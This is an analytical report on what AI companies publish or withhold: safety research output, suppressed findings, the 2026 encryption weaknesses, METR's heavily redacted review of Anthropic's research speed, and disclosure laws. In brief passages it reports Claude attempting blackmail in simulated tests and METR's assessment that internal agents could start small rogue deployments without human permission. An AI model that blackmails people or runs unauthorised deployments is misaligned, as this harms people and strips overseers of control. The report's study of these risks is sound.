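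By this count, the universities published 3,578 papers and the companies 1,527, but the companies' papers received about 120,000 citations and the universities' 79,000. The companies also devoted a larger share of their papers to safety and reliability, 16% compared with 12%. They concentrated on making models behave as intended and testing them before release, while universities did most of the research on bias.

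The researchers then searched titles and abstracts for eight topics connected with harm from AI products already in use. These topics appeared in 6% of the academic papers and 4% of the corporate ones.

| Topic | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 |
| Accuracy, including invented facts and coding errors | 28 | 24 |
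| Persuasion, flattery, addiction and reward hacking | 16 | 6 |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 |
| Audits and disclosure standards | 15 | 7 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 |

Accuracy is the exception, and it is also where customers and researchers most clearly want the same thing. Excluding accuracy, the shares are about 5% for universities and 3% for companies. Strauss and colleagues argue that companies have the best data on how people use their products but also the most to lose from publishing evidence of harm. They think the industry's concern with extreme future risks has also drawn attention away from everyday ones.

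The comparison probably understates what companies disclose. It excludes system cards, the reports released with new models, in which companies often describe tests for false statements and manipulation. A keyword search also misses relevant papers that use other words, and the collection lacks full data on one of OpenAI's most cited papers, about training models to follow instructions. Above all, readers cannot tell from published papers whether a company suppressed a study on addiction or never did one.

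### Whether companies withhold safety findings

Some current and former employees say that companies withhold unwelcome results. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, described a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research about the risks of highly capable AI, and said that communications staff had growing influence, according to Fortune (2024). Calvin French-Owen, another former employee, wrote in July 2025 that much of OpenAI's safety work remained unpublished.

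The most detailed allegations concern OpenAI's economic research. In December 2025 Wired reported that the company had become "more guarded" about publishing negative findings, such as evidence of job losses. At least two employees reportedly left over this. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*, one of them, data scientist Tom Cunningham, wrote in a parting message that the team was in effect OpenAI's advocacy arm. The team did publish a finding that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day. According to CleanTechnica's *OpenAI Pushing Propaganda Over Research, Researchers Who Quit Argue* (2025), OpenAI answered that it had only expanded the team's scope.

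Wired also reported that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, had told staff the company should build solutions as well as raise problems. A former OpenAI policy researcher said that in practice it was much harder to publish a problem without a solution. Such a rule may lead to more useful papers, but it delays the findings that are hardest to act on, including some that outsiders most need to know about.

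At both OpenAI and Google, some research on AI's effects on society now falls under the department that deals with governments and the public. OpenAI's chief economist reports to its head of global affairs. In August 2026 Google began moving its 90-person AI responsibility team from DeepMind to global affairs, which raised fears about the team's independence, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*. These arrangements give an executive responsible for the company's reputation authority over research that could damage it, though they do not prove that anyone has suppressed a result.

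Employees may also keep quiet out of caution. DeepMind's contracts forbade staff to criticise the company even after leaving, and in November 2026 researchers were petitioning to remove the clause. Google said it did not plan to enforce the clause against former staff and had always encouraged open discussion of safety. It dropped the clause from new contracts but left existing ones unchanged, according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*. A month earlier OpenAI had fired three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust", and they then accused the company of putting its own interests above safety (ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026)). They said their dismissal would make other safety staff afraid to raise concerns.

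Together, these accounts make it likely that commercial and reputational worries keep some safety findings private, but how many is unclear. Several of the accounts come from anonymous sources or from people who left after a disagreement, and few identify a particular result that a company withheld.

Much safety research probably stays private for ordinary reasons. A small improvement to a safety filter may not justify weeks of writing, and failed experiments seldom become papers. Some findings would be dangerous to publish, and others are hard to separate from work on making models more capable. For example, training models on human preferences began as a way to make them behave as people intended, then helped turn language models into profitable chatbots. A company that keeps similar work private today may be guarding a product, a safety technique or both.

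A technique that makes a model more reliable is worth more to a company if competitors lack it. Sandhaus and colleagues (2025) found that makers of self-driving cars were reluctant to share crash data partly because they treated safety knowledge as a competitive advantage. The same motive could affect AI companies, probably most strongly for techniques that prevent everyday failures. Customers will pay for a model that does not delete their files, but they have little reason to pay more for a slightly lower risk of global catastrophe, since everyone else would share the benefit.

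Companies sometimes publish results that embarrass them. Anthropic reported that Claude would attempt blackmail in simulated tests, and many news articles then portrayed Claude as unusually dangerous, although models from other companies behaved similarly. After such coverage, a communications department may advise against publishing another such paper.

Selective publication can mislead readers even if every paper is accurate. Suppose a company runs 20 safety tests and gets ten reassuring results and ten worrying ones. If it publishes eight of the reassuring results and four of the worrying ones, two thirds of the published results will be reassuring. Medicine had the same problem with drug trials, and leading journals responded by refusing to publish trials that researchers had not registered before enrolling patients. If AI companies registered safety studies this way, outsiders could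 at least see which ones never produced a published result.

Companies could also share unpublished safety research privately, through the Frontier Model Forum or a neutral intermediary that removes details useful for building stronger models. This would prevent some duplicated work and carry less risk of bad publicity, but universities and the public would learn nothing from it. The Forum's existing agreement does not cover safety methods in general.

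Strauss and colleagues would instead let outsiders do the research that companies avoid. Companies would provide records of how their systems behave in use, with protections for users' privacy. Approved academics would see limited samples, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand the rest. Companies and researchers would get some legal protection, because the records could otherwise become evidence in lawsuits. Outside researchers would depend less on companies' choice of topics, but companies could still withhold studies they have already finished.

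Any duty to publish safety research could also lead companies to do less of it or relabel it as capabilities research. A more modest rule would require companies to disclose their review procedures and how many papers they delay or refuse each year, but not what those papers contain.

### Proofs without training recipes

Since autumn 2026, companies have published major mathematical results found by models whose training they keep secret. In November, Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Lean's maintainers certified it the next day, as they report in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They did not need to know how Anthropic had built the model.

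OpenAI did something similar in October, when it published a machine-checked refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long certain logic problems take to solve. Other researchers posted simpler proofs within days, according to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Mathematicians could improve on the result using the published proof, but a competitor that wanted a model capable of finding such proofs would still have to work out how to train it.

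Such proofs are unusually safe for a company to publish. They advertise what its models can do, and anyone can verify them. But outsiders can test a claim about a better training method only if the company describes the method, which competitors can then use. Competitors can still learn from a proof that a capability is achievable, as they can from the warnings that members of the Frontier Model Forum share.

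## When findings are withheld because they are dangerous

Most of the research that AI companies keep private would only help competitors or embarrass the company if published, but some of it could help attackers. In 2026, for example, AI companies found weaknesses in the encryption that protects bank logins and private messages. Before publishing a full account of such a finding, a company has to judge whether it would do more to enable attacks or to prevent them.

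### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders more

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, proposed a test for whether to withhold findings, which starts with what attackers would know anyway. Secrecy prevents little harm if attackers could make the discovery themselves or get it from one another. Publication also does little harm if they lack the skill or money to use the findings. It therefore most helps attackers who can apply an idea but could not have come up with it. Attackers need to be fairly expert to use a bare idea unless it comes with working code, which amateurs can use too.

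Defenders may also know about the problem already, or be unable to use the information. Beyond that, the benefit to them depends on how many more people will look for a fix, whether a good one exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it.

Shevlane and Dafoe reject one common argument for publishing, that another group will soon publish the same thing. They want researchers to ask which rule the whole field should follow. Their analysis leaves out the general benefits of open science, which may justify publishing something that helps attackers a little.

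Software flaws usually pass the test. Suppose a program fails to check the length of a password, and an overlong one lets an intruder take control. Attackers may well find the flaw themselves. The maker can usually write a complete fix within weeks, and many computers install it automatically. Researchers therefore normally tell the maker first and publish later, often after a fixed deadline so that the maker cannot ignore them.

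A weakness in a widely used encryption method is much harder to repair than a coding error. Encryption relies on a mathematical problem that is practically impossible to solve without the key. If someone finds a much faster way to solve it, correcting the code will not help, because the software is working as designed. Organisations have to switch to a method that uses different mathematics, on servers, phones, cars and equipment that nobody has updated for years. The switch cannot protect messages that someone has already recorded. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes an advisory in which the National Security Agency (NSA), America's code-breaking agency, says that adversaries are collecting encrypted data to decrypt later.

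The discoverer can also warn people to switch without explaining how the attack works. The figures in this comparison are invented. They are based on the assumption that organisations switch sooner after any warning, but that attackers also learn from it that there is something to find.

| What the discoverer does | Attackers can use the weakness after | Organisations finish switching after | Time exposed |
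|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes the method | 3 months | 24 months | 21 months |
| Warns but withholds the method | 12 months | 24 months | 12 months |
| Keeps silent | 18 months | 60 months | 42 months |

Warning people without publishing the method works best here, provided they believe the warning. If the warning were so vague that organisations took 33 months to switch, they would be exposed for 21 months, the same as if the discoverer had published everything.

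### The 2026 cryptography case

AI companies and the American government chose to issue a warning without disclosing the method. Their public statements cover only the last few days of events, and nearly everything known about the earlier months comes from unnamed sources.

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that private conversations began in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not cracked it but believed they plausibly could with enough compute. The government asked them to pause this work, but VandeHei could not establish whether all three did.

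Two unnamed people told Reuters that all three companies had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request (*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, Reuters report in Geo News, 2026). They said Google's work nearly stopped in November, and one of them dated Anthropic's pause to October. The NSA did not answer Reuters' questions, but by 8 December it was disputing reports that it had asked for a pause (Barrett, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, 2026).

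Anthropic did publish other cryptographic work during this period. On 16 November it sent several outside cryptographers its results on lattices, the mathematics behind some of the new "post-quantum" standards, which are meant to withstand future quantum computers. It released the results on 30 November, and the cryptographers' panel, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) the same day. The panel found that Anthropic's attack would need vastly more computation against the current American standards than earlier attacks that were already far beyond practical reach. It expected the attack to improve and advised organisations to continue moving to post-quantum encryption.

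These results pass Shevlane and Dafoe's test fairly easily, because nobody can use the attack yet and cryptographers have time to develop alternatives. That may be why Anthropic could publish them despite the reported pause, though it may have finished the work before the pause began.

On 2 December, the NSA and two other cybersecurity agencies announced in a joint statement that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies did not consider this an "immediate and widespread threat". In a separate advisory, however, the NSA wrote of a "significant threat" and told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. Those operators already faced a deadline on 1 January (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

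Eight technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, supported the faster move that day. In *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, Paoletto quotes Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptography researcher, who called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare". On 3 December, NIST, which sets civilian encryption standards, said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards after assessing Anthropic's published research (NIST, 2026).

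The warnings were too vague for most people to interpret, but alarming enough that Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply and shares in cybersecurity companies rose. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) quotes an unnamed American official as saying, "Bank accounts are not being drained."

On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued a joint statement to calm these fears. Researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and had promptly told the government. The weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. They were withholding their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries, and adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks. They also planned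 to move their own systems to post-quantum encryption by the middle of 2027, instead of several years later.

Reuters' sources said the NSA had proposed security clearances for sensitive cryptography research at AI companies, limits on what customers can do with the companies' models, and a "first look" for the agency at significant code-breaking results. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide "who sees what when" in this field.

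### Earlier disputes over publication

The NSA first clashed with independent cryptographers in the 1970s. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published a way for two people to communicate secretly without first exchanging a key. The following year an NSA employee, writing as a private citizen, warned the engineers' society IEEE that presenting such work at an international conference might break arms-export rules. Two of Hellman's students were due to speak at such a conference that October. Hellman presented their papers himself on the advice of Stanford's lawyer, because the university could defend a professor more easily than a student.

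In 1978 the US government imposed secrecy orders on two cryptographic inventions, one of them by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. It lifted both after protests. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then sought an agreement with the universities, and in 1981 a study group recommended a voluntary system in which researchers could send the NSA their papers before publication. The agency could ask for changes, but the authors would decide whether to make them. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he thought even voluntary restraint was unnecessary and would harm research.

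Academics kept publishing, and their methods later made online banking and shopping possible. The NSA has not disclosed which foreign messages it could no longer read, so its loss is unknown. But the 1970s research mostly concerned how to build strong encryption, which protects whoever uses it, while the withheld findings of 2026 concern weaknesses in encryption that people already depend on. The benefits of publishing in the 1970s are therefore only weak evidence for publishing these findings.

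When OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 in February 2019, it published a paper and a small version of the model but withheld the larger versions because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It released one larger version in May, another in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. OpenAI called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from software security.

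Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version of OpenAI's full model before OpenAI released it, to show that a malicious group could do the same. They were able to because OpenAI had disclosed most of the method and withheld mainly the weights. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI instead withheld the method and disclosed only that the weaknesses exist.

Shevlane and Dafoe thought both critics and defenders of OpenAI's decision relied too much on the comparison with software flaws. A company can repair a program, but it cannot issue an update that stops people from trusting plausible text. Automatic detection is only a partial remedy. Researchers at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that could both write fake news and help detect it. When they removed the articles their detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect. Shevlane and Dafoe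 tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do security more harm than good in a significant fraction of cases.

OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse when it released the full GPT-2. This does not settle whether the delay was worthwhile, because misuse is hard to detect and nobody can observe what would have happened had OpenAI released everything in February.

### What the American government can legally restrict

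The First Amendment, which protects free speech, makes it very hard for the American government to stop a publication in advance. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. A judge did block a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb in 1979, but the government dropped that case after similar information appeared elsewhere. The government had relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which treats nuclear weapon designs as secret even if a private citizen works them out, but no equivalent law covers cryptography.

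The government's other powers apply only in certain circumstances:

| Power | When it applies | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Invention Secrecy Act | Someone applies for a patent | A company can avoid it by not applying |
| Classification | The government owns, produces or controls the information | Independent private research normally falls outside it |
| Export controls | A company shares certain unpublished technology with foreigners, including some staff in the United States | They generally do not cover openly published research |
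| Security clearances | A person agrees to secrecy in return for access | Someone has to make researchers accept one |

In 1978 Justice Department lawyers concluded that the government could not constitutionally use arms-export rules to make scientists get approval before publishing cryptographic ideas. A federal appeals court reached a similar conclusion about encryption code in 1999, though it later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case. By then the government was abandoning most of its controls on encryption software.

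People who hold security clearances sign secrecy agreements that courts enforce. A researcher who accepted a clearance could lose the freedom to publish work that the government would otherwise find very hard to suppress. Companies would also have to keep most of their foreign experts away from the research or seek exemptions. One of Reuters' sources said that some non-American cryptographers might even have their own work classified and lose access to it.

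Officials may also try to persuade a company to keep quiet, but the Supreme Court confirmed in 2024 that they may not use threats to suppress speech. A company that needs government contracts or approvals may still find a request hard to refuse. VandeHei, again without naming his sources, reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and compares the NSA's role to "a secret regulatory regime". As long as the companies comply without suing, no court will decide whether such pressure is lawful.

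### Repair time and unaccountable secrecy

Withholding the attack methods for a while is justified. Publishing them would help attackers immediately, while even Anthropic and OpenAI need until the middle of 2027 to protect all their own systems. But the methods may not stay secret that long. The two companies found weaknesses independently, so others can probably find them too. One of Reuters' sources cited estimates that Chinese models are 90 days behind American ones, though the unreleased models that found these weaknesses are probably further ahead.

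The reported pause in research is harder to justify. It would leave defenders knowing less about which other methods are weak, while foreign developers kept looking for weaknesses. Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". The best argument for a pause is that China might steal the work, a fear that VandeHei attributes to intelligence officials. Whether the risk of theft outweighs the benefit to defenders depends on how well the companies, which mostly oversee their own security, protect their research.

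The NSA also has a conflict of interest, since a weakness that helps it read foreign messages loses its value once everyone has repaired it. With a first look, it would learn of each new weakness before the people who need to fix it. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) asks whether the agency already knew about the weaknesses that the AI companies found. There is no public evidence that it did, and only people with access to classified information could answer.

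As Soghoian understands it, experts who know the details have promised secrecy and could lose access to further information if they spoke. Everyone else has to rely on hints and rumours. He fears this will lead organisations to panic and replace their encryption without proper testing, bringing down important systems.

If the companies warned the government in the summer, as VandeHei reports, the public lost months when it could have begun repairs. The government may have needed some of that time to assess the findings and prepare its advice. Secrecy about the dates is especially hard to check, because without them outsiders cannot tell how long the delay was or whether it was reasonable.

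Soghoian wants the government to brief independent cryptographers and let them speak publicly, and he wants NIST, not the NSA, to speak for the government. CIRG's review of the lattice results shows how part of this could work. Outside experts had two weeks to study the findings, then told the public how serious they were. For weaknesses that must stay secret longer, a similar panel could confirm how urgent the repairs are without describing an attack. It could also check at fixed intervals whether enough systems have switched to make publication safe.

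## What evaluators, lawmakers and the public may see

CIRG's verdict on the lattice results was easy to check because Anthropic published the papers the same day. The evaluation organisation METR worked under much tighter limits when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It published its conclusions on 5 November 2026 without most of the supporting evidence.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

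From 12 August to 29 October, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company. They interviewed about fifteen employees and went through internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, only free use of Anthropic's models, mainly to analyse data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what else it received, which includes measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning and forecasts for a future model. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI.)

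Anthropic could turn down individual requests. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and was not given the chance. METR did see their test scores and the date each became available to most employees. Outsiders normally date a model by its public launch, so they miss the earlier months when its developer is already using it to build its successor. The internal dates let METR put models Anthropic had never released on the same timeline as those it sold.

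Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Well-specified tasks, such as repairing a program until it passes its tests, have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. METR wrote that it would not have been surprised if the rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

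### How METR measured the pace

The published part of the evidence rests on AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests into one scale. The original, Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, uses the approach of Ho and colleagues, who estimated the models' capability and the tests' difficulty together. METR then compared two rates of growth:

acceleration = (points gained per year since October 2025) / (points gained per year before)

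METR's central estimate was that Anthropic's best score rose 1.9 times as fast over the past year as it had before. Other ways of analysing the scores gave different estimates.

| Analysis | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 |
| 95% interval for the main analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out the choice of models and the assumption about how test difficulty is distributed, and that assumption matters a great deal. If a company's models master an easy set of problems one year, a hard set the next and a very hard set the year after, an analyst who places the three sets at equal distances on the scale will find steady progress. One who places the last two twice as far apart as the first two will find that the pace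 doubled. According to Brinsa, METR thought most of the alternatives it tried fitted the data about equally well. The tests are also becoming less able to measure ability at the top of the scale, where the newest models are.

METR gave two possible reasons for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Anthropic may also have had an unusually slow period before October 2025.

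The private data was most useful in answering a different doubt. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at released models could argue that Anthropic had made a single jump with Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace. The data on unreleased models makes that argument much harder to defend.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, though other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. If the effects of these causes are additive, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's help.

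In interviews, one researcher said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program, and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, which METR treated as very loose evidence, staff said on average that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. Under Greenblatt's formula, 12 times the labour with the same compute would speed up research by a factor of 12^0.55, or 3.9, well above what METR found. Either staff overestimate their speed or compute limits research more than the formula assumes.

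### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's text. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had used this right and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing material, which they did. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that the material could accelerate other developers.

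METR published a table of what it had seen but could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports one of the most important findings, that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop research at Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year. The public cannot test this conclusion because Anthropic cut the analysis of bottlenecks.

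Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", as METR put it. This reliance matters more because METR says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and its own team did not fully agree. Another group with the same documents might have arrived at a different figure, such as 1.5.

Sam McCandlish, who is responsible for Anthropic's scaling safety policy, defended the redactions on X. He admitted they made METR's work harder to check, but argued the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. His argument is strongest for details of method, such as which stage of training has sped up most and what Anthropic changed there. It is weaker for totals, from which a competitor could learn how much improvement is available but not how to get it. Anthropic's view of what must stay secret can also change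 quickly, since a month later it published its record of pretraining loss.

Halfway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR therefore did not verify the 6% share for safety that Anthropic published in September. METR also disclosed that one member of the team had a conflict of interest, having discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

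Small differences between the public and private versions of a report can matter. Anthropic's public Risk Report of August 2026 described the speed-up from AI as considerable but less than a doubling. According to Brinsa, the private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate of a factor of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

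The wording mattered because Anthropic has a threshold for acceleration, meant as an early warning. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. People who read only Anthropic's version had little reason to suspect this.

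### The spring report on four companies

Earlier in 2026, METR examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. It assessed whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company let METR test its most capable internal model and read the model's unedited reasoning. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them withstand a determined effort to stop them.

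None of the four companies had a right to approve the final report, an improvement on earlier contracts that required METR to submit some reports for approval. The companies saw a draft a week before publication and could suggest corrections. But each could remove non-public information about itself, and any company could leave the project without the public finding out. METR mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, and it noted only a few.

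The subject matter probably explains much of the difference. An evaluator judging whether an agent might escape control needs to know what the agent can do and who is watching it. A company can reveal a good deal of this without helping anyone train a better model. But to judge how fast research is moving, the evaluator needs the research results themselves. Redactions are therefore likely to be heaviest where outsiders are trying to find out how close AI is to improving itself.

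METR says it needs good relations with the companies, so it set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to its findings. It also says it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. By autumn it was publicly criticising the extent of Anthropic's redactions, while acknowledging that such criticism could affect its future access.

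### What companies wanted in evaluators' contracts

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" a few days later. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two unnamed people who said both companies were privately asking for significant control over what evaluators could publish.

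The companies feared that evaluators working on their premises might carry secrets to competitors. One proposal would have employees observe the evaluators at work, and another would bar evaluators from working at two developers at the same time. The second rule would protect secrets but also keep an evaluator from noticing that two companies had the same problem. Another person told Reuters that arguments arise because the information companies most want to protect can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk.

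*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control on 5 October, and that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that it keeps a right to review and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports. It usually removes confidential details, and evaluators can say when it has made large cuts.

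A week later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR would get access similar to an employee's. It explained that some information must stay private because it could help malicious people or because, like information about compute and training, it is commercially sensitive. METR's November report shows that under these promises METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, while Anthropic kept control of much of the evidence.

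Companies also choose who evaluates them. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company, though it says pooled or government funding would be better, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. In September, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a British government AI safety institute for testing (Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*).

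### A parliamentary committee asks for the full report

On 27 November Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted report by 4 December or, failing that, a reason for each redaction (Faisal, 2026, *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*).

Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on the day of the deadline. White (2026) wrote that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. She gave one general reason for all the redactions, which was that the missing information was highly commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. She accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard to verify, and called this a trade-off that Anthropic would continue to assess.

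Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He accepted that there was a case for keeping the material out of the public report, but argued that it could still be shown privately to a committee whose job is to scrutinise the technology. He added that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety.

Byrne has the stronger argument on the stated reason, because a few members of Parliament reading a document in private would not help a competitor train a model. Anthropic might still worry about a leak or a later decision to publish. In 2018 another Commons committee obtained internal Facebook documents that a Californian court had sealed, and published many of them. Members of Parliament have legal immunity for what they publish in this way, so Anthropic would have to trust the committee's promise.

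American lawmakers have stronger tools, because a congressional committee can subpoena documents and trade secrecy alone is not a valid reason to refuse. Mowshowitz, who was willing to accept the redactions in order to get any report at all, suggests that Congress issue such a subpoena. A committee can read the documents in private, but it too could decide to release them.

### What the law requires

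Byrne could only ask, partly because Britain has no law requiring AI developers to disclose this kind of information. California, New York and the European Union have such laws, but these differ in how they treat trade secrets.

| Law | What the public gets | What officials get | Trade secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Safety framework; a report with each new frontier model | Summaries of risks from internal use; reports of serious incidents | The company may redact them but must describe what it removed and why |
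| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Safety framework and information on new models | Reports of serious incidents, within 72 hours | Redactions on much the same terms as in California |
| EU AI Act, with duties for general-purpose models since August 2025 | Summary of training data | Technical documentation on request; reports of serious incidents for the most capable models | Officials may see them and must keep them confidential |

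SB 53 places its heaviest duties on companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Their safety frameworks must explain how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. These companies must report a serious incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. The public cannot obtain these reports through public-records requests. A company that redacts a published document must keep the full version for five years, but no official routinely compares the two versions.

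Kaplan's disclosure about compute reveals a weakness in this law. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later reinforcement learning and fine-tuning. If Kaplan counts the same way, most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 fall below that threshold, and the company does not have to publish a report on them. As methods improve, increasingly capable models will fall outside the definition.

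The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter than the final law and let the attorney general see a developer's safety plan with only the redactions that federal law requires. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law that December after negotiating changes that brought it much closer to California's. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee it. Earlier that month, President Trump had ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law.

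The European rules give officials the most detailed information. Developers must keep documentation of a model's design, training methods, data and compute, and give it to the European Commission's AI Office on request. They cannot withhold documents because they contain trade secrets, though officials must keep those secrets confidential. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but not Meta, also signed a voluntary code of practice under which developers send the AI Office unredacted safety frameworks and model reports.

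However, these rules mainly apply to models on the European market and may not cover a model that a company uses only for its own research. SB 53 does cover internal use, but it requires only a summary of the risks. None of the three laws would give the public the evidence missing from METR's report, and none requires a developer to measure how much AI is speeding up its research.

### How open companies are in practice

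The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project by researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures what companies tell the public. Alexander Wan, Kevin Klyman and colleagues published the third edition in December 2025. They scored 13 companies on 100 items about how each company builds its main model, what the model can do and how people use it, giving one point for each item the company disclosed.

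| Company | Score in 2025 |
|---|---|
| IBM | 95 |
| Anthropic | 46 |
| Google | 41 |
| Amazon | 39 |
| OpenAI | 35 |
| DeepSeek | 32 |
| Meta | 31 |
| Alibaba | 26 |
| Mistral | 18 |
| xAI | 14 |

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41, but much of that drop came from a change in which companies were included. Several open developers left the index, and secretive ones such as xAI joined it. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell from 55 to 49. That decline would have been sharper if IBM had not risen from 64 to 95. The average for the other eight fell from 54 to about 44, with the largest losses at Meta (from 60 to 31) and Mistral (from 55 to 18). The researchers had also revised the questions, so part of the decline may reflect a harder test.

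DeepSeek publishes its weights and describes its methods in detail, yet it scored slightly lower on the index than OpenAI, which keeps its best models closed. The index also covers where training data came from, who labelled it and what effects the model has had, none of which an engineer needs to know to copy a training method. A company's score is therefore not a reliable measure of how much competitors learn from it. The companies disclosed least about training data, training compute, and the use and effects of their models.

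### Ways to check what a company withholds

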